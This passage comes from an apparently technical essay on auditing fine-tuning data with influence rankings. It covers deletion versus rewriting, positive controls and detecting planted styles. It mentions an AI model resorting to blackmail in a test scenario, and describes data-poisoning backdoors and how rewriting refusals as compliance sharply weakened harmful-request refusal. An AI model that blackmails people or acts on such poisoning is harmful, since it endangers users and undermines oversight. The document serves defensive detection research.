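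Rosser and Lee repeated some tests on the model from before mid-training, to weaken that stage's influence. After four times as much tuning, this model became a coherent assistant with mostly the same habits. Deletion now worked somewhat better, especially when they deleted 10% of the examples to remove validation of feelings, and the coding-only model differed more from the fully tuned one. The persona explanation predicts both changes. But the model had no working assistant persona before tuning, when it gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, and deletion still worked less well than they expected.

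### Limits of the OLMo 3 study

The tuned model was trained with LoRA on only 1% of the data, and it gave usable answers half as often as the published model, which did so 98% of the time. With so little training, most of what it learned may have been how to answer at all. Full tuning on the whole dataset could teach habits more deeply, and removing the examples that taught them might then have a larger effect.

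Models that scored low on a habit often scored low as assistants too, as in the failed run for ethical frameworks. Random deletion can therefore seem to weaken a habit by producing a worse assistant, which makes it harder to show that targeted deletion weakens it more.

Poor scoring methods are a less likely cause, because the same team's judge and probe had worked well on risky financial advice. That advice taught the model something that the ordinary conversations did not.

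### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update, compares deletion with replacement. The researchers tuned a Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data, with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tuned model showed two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's traits. It doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Neither trait carried over when the researchers used OLMo's original answers to the same prompts.

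The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible for each trait. They selected the 734 prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date to study doubts about the date, and the 540 for which either answer involved role-play to study blackmail. Replacing the answers to just these prompts with OLMo's removed the trait, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Google DeepMind suggests that when direct examples are removed, related behaviour "leaks in" from the rest of the data. The researchers are unsure whether the model generalises from milder versions of the behaviour or infers a whole persona from the remaining answers.

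This result is less discouraging for an auditor looking for a planted style. Gemini had written all the remaining answers, so they could still carry its habits. But if someone plants a pirate voice in 0.1% of a dataset, the rest is in plain English and already trains the model to write that way.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison with influence scores in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. The main behaviour they study is abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They computed EK-FAC scores for 64,000 examples from a version of Tulu 3, using 300 abstentions as queries. They took 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) from each end of the ranking and either deleted them, doubled their weight in training or rewrote their responses. They then retrained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, keeping the data in the same order each time.

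Deleting or doubling examples had weak, unstable effects, and neither reliably worked better on influential examples than on random ones. Deleting the examples that were supposed to encourage abstention sometimes increased it. Changing the weight or the number of deleted examples produced no consistent pattern.

Rewriting worked much better. The table shows how often each model abstained from answering unanswerable questions after the 1,600 responses were rewritten as statements such as "I am unable to provide a useful response."

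| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Top of the ranking rewritten | Bottom of the ranking rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting influential examples beat rewriting random ones by 2 to 16 percentage points, and the effect generally grew as Luo and colleagues increased the number of rewritten examples from 800 to 3,200. Some of the gain came from models abstaining too readily. On Qwen3.5-2B, for instance, the share of abstentions that were justified fell from 75% to 69% after rewriting the top-ranked examples, and to 64% after rewriting the bottom-ranked ones.

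The contrast was sharper for refusal of harmful requests. OLMo2-7B scored 84.1% for safety on HarmBench, a set of such requests. Deleting the 1,600 examples that most encouraged refusal lowered the score to 82.5%, while deleting random examples lowered it to 80.6%. Rewriting the responses in the top-ranked examples as promises to comply lowered it to 41.6%, while rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 63.1%.

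Rosser and Lee could remove refusal by deletion, but they deleted at least 10% of their data, four times the share that Luo and colleagues deleted. Tulu 3 contains many refusals, so deleting 1,600 examples may leave enough of them to teach the behaviour.

### Why rewriting has a larger effect

Deleting an example takes away its push on the model, while rewriting also adds a new one. If *I*(*x*, *y*) is the influence score of instruction *x* with response *y*, and $\tilde{y}$ is the rewritten response, the predicted changes are proportional to

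$$\text{deletion: } -I(x,y), \qquad \text{rewriting: } I(x,\tilde{y}) - I(x,y).$$

In the earlier two-parameter example, the pirate-voiced recipe had a contrast score of 6 and the plain recipe had a score of −1.5. Deleting the pirate-voiced recipe lowers the total by 6, and replacing it with the plain one lowers the total by 7.5. The difference is modest because a plain recipe has little to do with pirates. Luo and colleagues made more drastic changes in their experiment, replacing whole answers with explicit statements of the opposite behaviour.

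Those replacements in effect plant a behaviour in 2.5% of the data. The experiment therefore shows which prompts are effective places to plant it, but it doesn't show which original responses caused the behaviour. Luo and colleagues found that many of the influential examples already involved unanswerable questions, so the rewritten responses taught the model to abstain on the kind of question the test used. The attack on Joe Biden's image was likewise far more effective when its poisoned examples were on topic.

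Influence still contributed something beyond topic. Luo and colleagues also selected examples with a probe for unanswerable questions. When they rewrote those responses to encourage abstention, the gain was much smaller than with examples selected by influence, probably because many of the probe-selected responses already abstained. On OLMo2-1B, selecting examples by influence also led to larger lasting changes than selecting them by plain gradient similarity and several other methods.

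### What this implies for a planted style

Deletion has worked better when the model clearly learned a behaviour from the data under test. Kowal and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by deleting top-ranked examples. They also found that training on only the top 10–20% could make a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* removed influential sentences that support a grammatical pattern without containing it. In all 75 pairs of retrained models, accuracy fell further than it did after matched random removal.

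Ai2 reports a similar result for social reasoning in its model OLMo 3. The model's score on a social reasoning test fell further when researchers made it "unlearn" the literary documents with the most influence on that ability than when they made it unlearn random literary documents. Unlearning changes a finished model instead of retraining it, so this result is weaker evidence about what the model would have learned without those documents.

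A pirate voice that appears only because of planted examples should resemble these cases more than the habits of OLMo 3. A base model can write pirate dialogue, but ordinary tuning data doesn't train it to use that voice for tax advice, so deleting every planted example should remove the style. Bhalla and colleagues assume this in the experiment closest to a planted style. They rewrote 5% of the instruction-tuning responses to display a trait such as cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence or talk of goblins, and planted the same trait in 5% of the preference data. They did not test deleting whole examples, because deleting all the planted ones would give an ordinary training run.

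Removing only the tokens that displayed the trait was less reliable for broad traits than for the goblin trait, which depends on particular words. Cheerfulness can show in almost every sentence, so a filter that removes only the most obviously cheerful words leaves much of it behind.

A real ranking would also miss some planted examples, and whether the style survives could depend on how many. If an auditor deletes 34 of 52 planted examples, the remaining 18 might or might not be enough to teach the style. *PoisonForge* needed only ten, though in a dataset of about 1,000. None of these experiments measures how a planted style fades as an auditor deletes more of its examples in order of influence, with random deletion for comparison. The 20% deletion behind SafeTulu shows that a gradient ranking can guide useful removal, but that deletion was meant to increase resistance to attack.

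The outcome may also depend on the style. If someone plants cheerfulness or a habit of presenting both sides, the model may show some of it after ordinary tuning, so even deleting every planted example would remove only the excess. An auditor could measure that baseline by tuning the same base model on data known to be clean. Whether or not ordinary tuning also produces the style, replacing the flagged answers with plain ones might work better than deleting them, since the replacements would teach the model to answer the same prompts plainly. Luo and colleagues leave such behaviours to future work because their method suits behaviours with a clear opposite, such as abstaining as opposed to answering.

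## How would an auditor use a ranking, and how far could the result be trusted?

An auditor can use a ranking to decide which examples to read first. How much the auditor can conclude from them depends on how many examples are planted and how well the ranking works for the planted style. A real auditor knows neither, so the hypothetical audit below assumes values for both and then varies them.

### An illustrative audit

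Suppose users complain that a fine-tuned model has become sarcastic. Its training set has 50,000 examples, and someone has rewritten 250 of the responses (0.5%) in a sarcastic tone. The auditor collects sarcastic answers from the model to use as queries and writes a plain version of each for contrast. The auditor then scores the whole dataset and sets aside the 2,500 highest-scoring examples.

If the top 2,500 include 70% of the planted examples, they contain 175 of them, a precision of 7% and a fourteenfold enrichment over the whole dataset. Even a perfect ranking would reach a precision of only 10%, because there are only 250 planted examples. Gradient methods found 59% to 75% in Pan and colleagues' science-fiction test, but the queries in that test contained the trigger, so 70% is probably optimistic for a style without one.

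The auditor now reads 100 examples drawn at random from the top 2,500. On average seven are planted, and the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1 - 0.93^{100} \approx 99.9\%.$$

For 100 examples drawn from the whole dataset, the chance of at least one planted example is $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or about 39%. The gap is wider for at least three planted examples, where the chance is 98% in the sample from the top of the ranking and about 1% in the sample from the whole dataset.

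Reading the first 100 in order might find more planted examples, but a random sample lets the auditor estimate their share of the whole group. Seven sarcastic answers in a sample of 100 suggest a share between 3% and 14%, or roughly 75 to 350 of the 2,500.

Once the auditor can describe the style, an LLM judge can search all 50,000 examples for it, including the 75 planted ones that the ranking missed. Deleting the top 2,500 instead would remove 2,325 clean examples and leave those 75 in place, which is more than the 52 that the smaller attack on Joe Biden's image needed.

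### Rarer planted examples and failed rankings

The table shows the calculation repeated with a tenth as many planted examples, and with a ranking no better than chance. The last two columns give the results for an auditor who reads 100 random examples from the top 2,500.

| Planted examples | Ranking | Average number in top 2,500 | Precision | Chance of seeing at least one | Chance of seeing at least three |
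|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (0.5%) | Finds 70% | 175 | 7% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 250 (0.5%) | Chance | 12.5 | 0.5% | 39% | 1% |
| 25 (0.05%) | Finds 70% | 17.5 | 0.7% | 51% | 3% |
| 25 (0.05%) | Chance | 1.25 | 0.05% | 5% | Below 0.01% |

With 25 planted examples, the enrichment is still fourteenfold, but the auditor has only a 50% chance of seeing any of them. For a 95% chance of seeing three, the auditor would have to read about 800 of the 2,500 examples. The second and third rows also look much alike to a reader, although the ranking failed in one and worked in the other.

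A smaller share of planted examples may do just as much harm. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. If planted styles behave like this backdoor, a larger dataset makes the auditor's job harder but not the attacker's. In a dataset of 500,000 examples, the same 250 planted examples would make up 0.05%. A ranking that put 70% of them in the top 5% would have a precision of 0.7%, as in the third row.

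### Testing the ranking with a positive control

A real auditor can't assume that the ranking finds 70% of the planted examples. A positive control measures the figure for a style that the auditor plants on purpose:

1. Copy the dataset and rewrite 250 randomly chosen responses in a known style, such as legal prose. Keep their content, length and layout, so that only the style sets them apart.
2. Train the same base model on the copy, with the same settings as the audited model.
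3. Check that the new model has learned the style. If it hasn't, the planted examples had no effect for the ranking to trace.
4. Collect styled answers from the new model, use them as queries, and count how many of the 250 rank in the top 2,500.

The settings in the second step matter because a smaller training run can produce a different result. *Under the Influence* found that rankings identified reflexive sentences more precisely when the models were trained on less text.

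If the control recovers 175 of 250 examples, the sampling error is about six percentage points either way. With 25 planted examples, it would be about 18 points. Differences between training runs add to this error, so the auditor should repeat the control with several random seeds.

The control should also contain a realistic number of planted examples. *STRIDE* (2026) tests whether attribution methods can find leaked mathematics problems in a model's training data. Its lowest contamination rate, 0.5%, corresponds to 22 problems, but each problem appears 100 times in a pool of about 22,600 examples, so the copies make up almost 10% of the pool. Success on this test would be weak evidence that a method could find 250 different examples among 50,000.

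For two of its methods, *STRIDE* counts a leaked problem as found if its score is among the 100 highest or 100 lowest, because gradient methods can give relevant examples strongly negative scores. A positive control would show an auditor whether planted examples are ranked near the bottom of the list instead of the top.

### What a successful control shows

A successful control test shows that the method, the code and the way of choosing queries can find one style at one frequency. They may not find an unknown style. In Li and colleagues' tests of RepT, planted examples made up 90% to 98% of the top ten ranked by LESS when they were harmful, but only 6% to 24% when they carried the sentiment backdoor. An auditor who had used the harmful examples as the control would have greatly overestimated how well LESS finds the backdoor.

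Planted examples can be harder to find when there are more of them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* taught a model 50 invented functions, each of which always returned the same value. With one training document per function, TRAK, a gradient method, had a recall of about 0.9. With 50 documents per function, it fell below 0.1, and EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Chance recall is about 0.02 in both cases. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the queries brought TRAK's recall close to zero.

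Part of the problem lies in the usual loss, $-\log p$, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Its gradient is related to that of the negative log-odds by

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big).$$

At *p* = 0.99, the factor 1 − *p* reduces the gradient to a hundredth of its log-odds value. A model that has learned a planted style thoroughly may assign this probability to the style's most typical words, which would then add little to the score. Using log-odds and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the recall of plain dot products from 0.01 to 1.00 on one version of the function data.

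An auditor can use a failed control to look for improvements like these. But if the auditor chooses the settings that do best on one planted style, the results on that style will exaggerate how well the settings work in general. Planting a second style after fixing the settings gives a fairer estimate. Controls with several dissimilar styles are better still, and the lowest recall among them is a safer guide to recall on an unknown style than the average.

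### When the top of the list looks normal

Suppose the auditor reads 100 random examples from the top 2,500 and finds nothing suspicious. With 95% confidence, planted examples make up less than about 3% of that group, since a share of 3% would leave a sample of 100 empty only 5% of the time. That allows up to 75 planted examples in the top 2,500. If the ranking places a fraction *r* of all planted examples there, the limit for the whole dataset is roughly

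$$\frac{75}{r}.$$

With *r* = 0.7, the limit is about 107 planted examples. With a ranking no better than chance, *r* is 0.05 and the limit is 1,500, the same as from reading 100 random examples. Finding nothing unusual at the top of the ranking is therefore weak evidence that the data is clean, unless the auditor has good reason to think the ranking works for the planted style.

The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every planted example. If the reader recognises only half of them, the limits double. The auditor can measure the share recognised by adding examples from the positive control to the reading sample without telling the reader.

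Examples with a large effect may not look unusual. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* had a language model rate harmful advice for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and potential for harm. Influence scores correlated only moderately with wrongness and overconfidence, and choosing training data by these ratings changed the rate of misaligned answers less than choosing it by influence did. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier gradient search for data that weakens safety. It mostly returned lists, bullet points and mathematics questions, which few readers would find suspicious.

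### When something looks odd

One strange example is weak evidence of a planted style, because ordinary datasets contain strange examples too. If 1% of clean examples would seem odd to a reader, a sample of 100 clean examples has a 63% chance of containing at least one odd one.

Several examples with the same oddity are better evidence than one, but a ranking puts examples that resemble the queries near the top whether or not anyone planted them, as LESS did with letter answers. In Jiao and colleagues' harder test, many of the top 100 examples were harmless look-alikes instead of the unsafe examples that should have ranked there.

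A cluster of sarcastic answers could be responses to requests for comedy sketches, so the auditor should check whether the instructions called for sarcasm and whether the answers share a source. Sarcasm that nobody requested could still be an accident, as OpenAI's goblins were.

### Checking a suspicion

A random comparison sample shows whether the pattern is more common at the top of the ranking. The auditor can mix 100 examples from the top 2,500 with 100 from the whole dataset, hide the ranks, and have someone mark the sarcastic ones. In the illustration, the first group would contain about seven sarcastic examples and the second usually none or one. If sarcasm were equally common in the top 2,500 and the whole dataset, a result at least as lopsided as seven to zero would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as seven to one about 6%, so a larger sample may be necessary.

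The auditor should count the pattern in fresh examples, not in the ones that first suggested it, because any 100 examples are likely to have something in common. Choosing comparison examples of similar length, layout and topic also helps separate the style from features that often accompany it.

A second method is most useful if it relies on different evidence, so a second gradient ranking adds relatively little. Agreement between different families of methods is more informative, but Schoenegger and Roth found that it can partly reflect shared words and quirks of the prompt format. Sun and colleagues compare the tuned model with its base model without using the training data, so a chance resemblance between training examples and queries can't affect the result. Their string search would miss sarcasm, but an LLM judge could rate both models' answers to the same prompts for it.

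An auditor can test whether the suspicious examples cause the behaviour by retraining without them. What this test measures depends on how the random examples for the control run are chosen. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, separates two questions: whether removing examples with a given property changes the behaviour at all, and whether the ranking picks out the most influential examples among them.

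For the sarcastic model, the auditor could answer the first question by removing all 250 sarcastic examples in one run and 250 random clean ones in another. To answer the second, the auditor could remove the 100 highest-ranked sarcastic examples in one run and 100 random sarcastic ones in another. Both comparisons need several pairs of runs with matching random seeds.

If the sarcasm persists, the removed examples may still have contributed to it, since the remaining data or the base model's tendencies can sustain a style, as they did for most of OLMo 3's styles. If the sarcasm disappears only when the sarcastic examples are removed, those examples caused it, but the auditor still has to find out how they got into the dataset.
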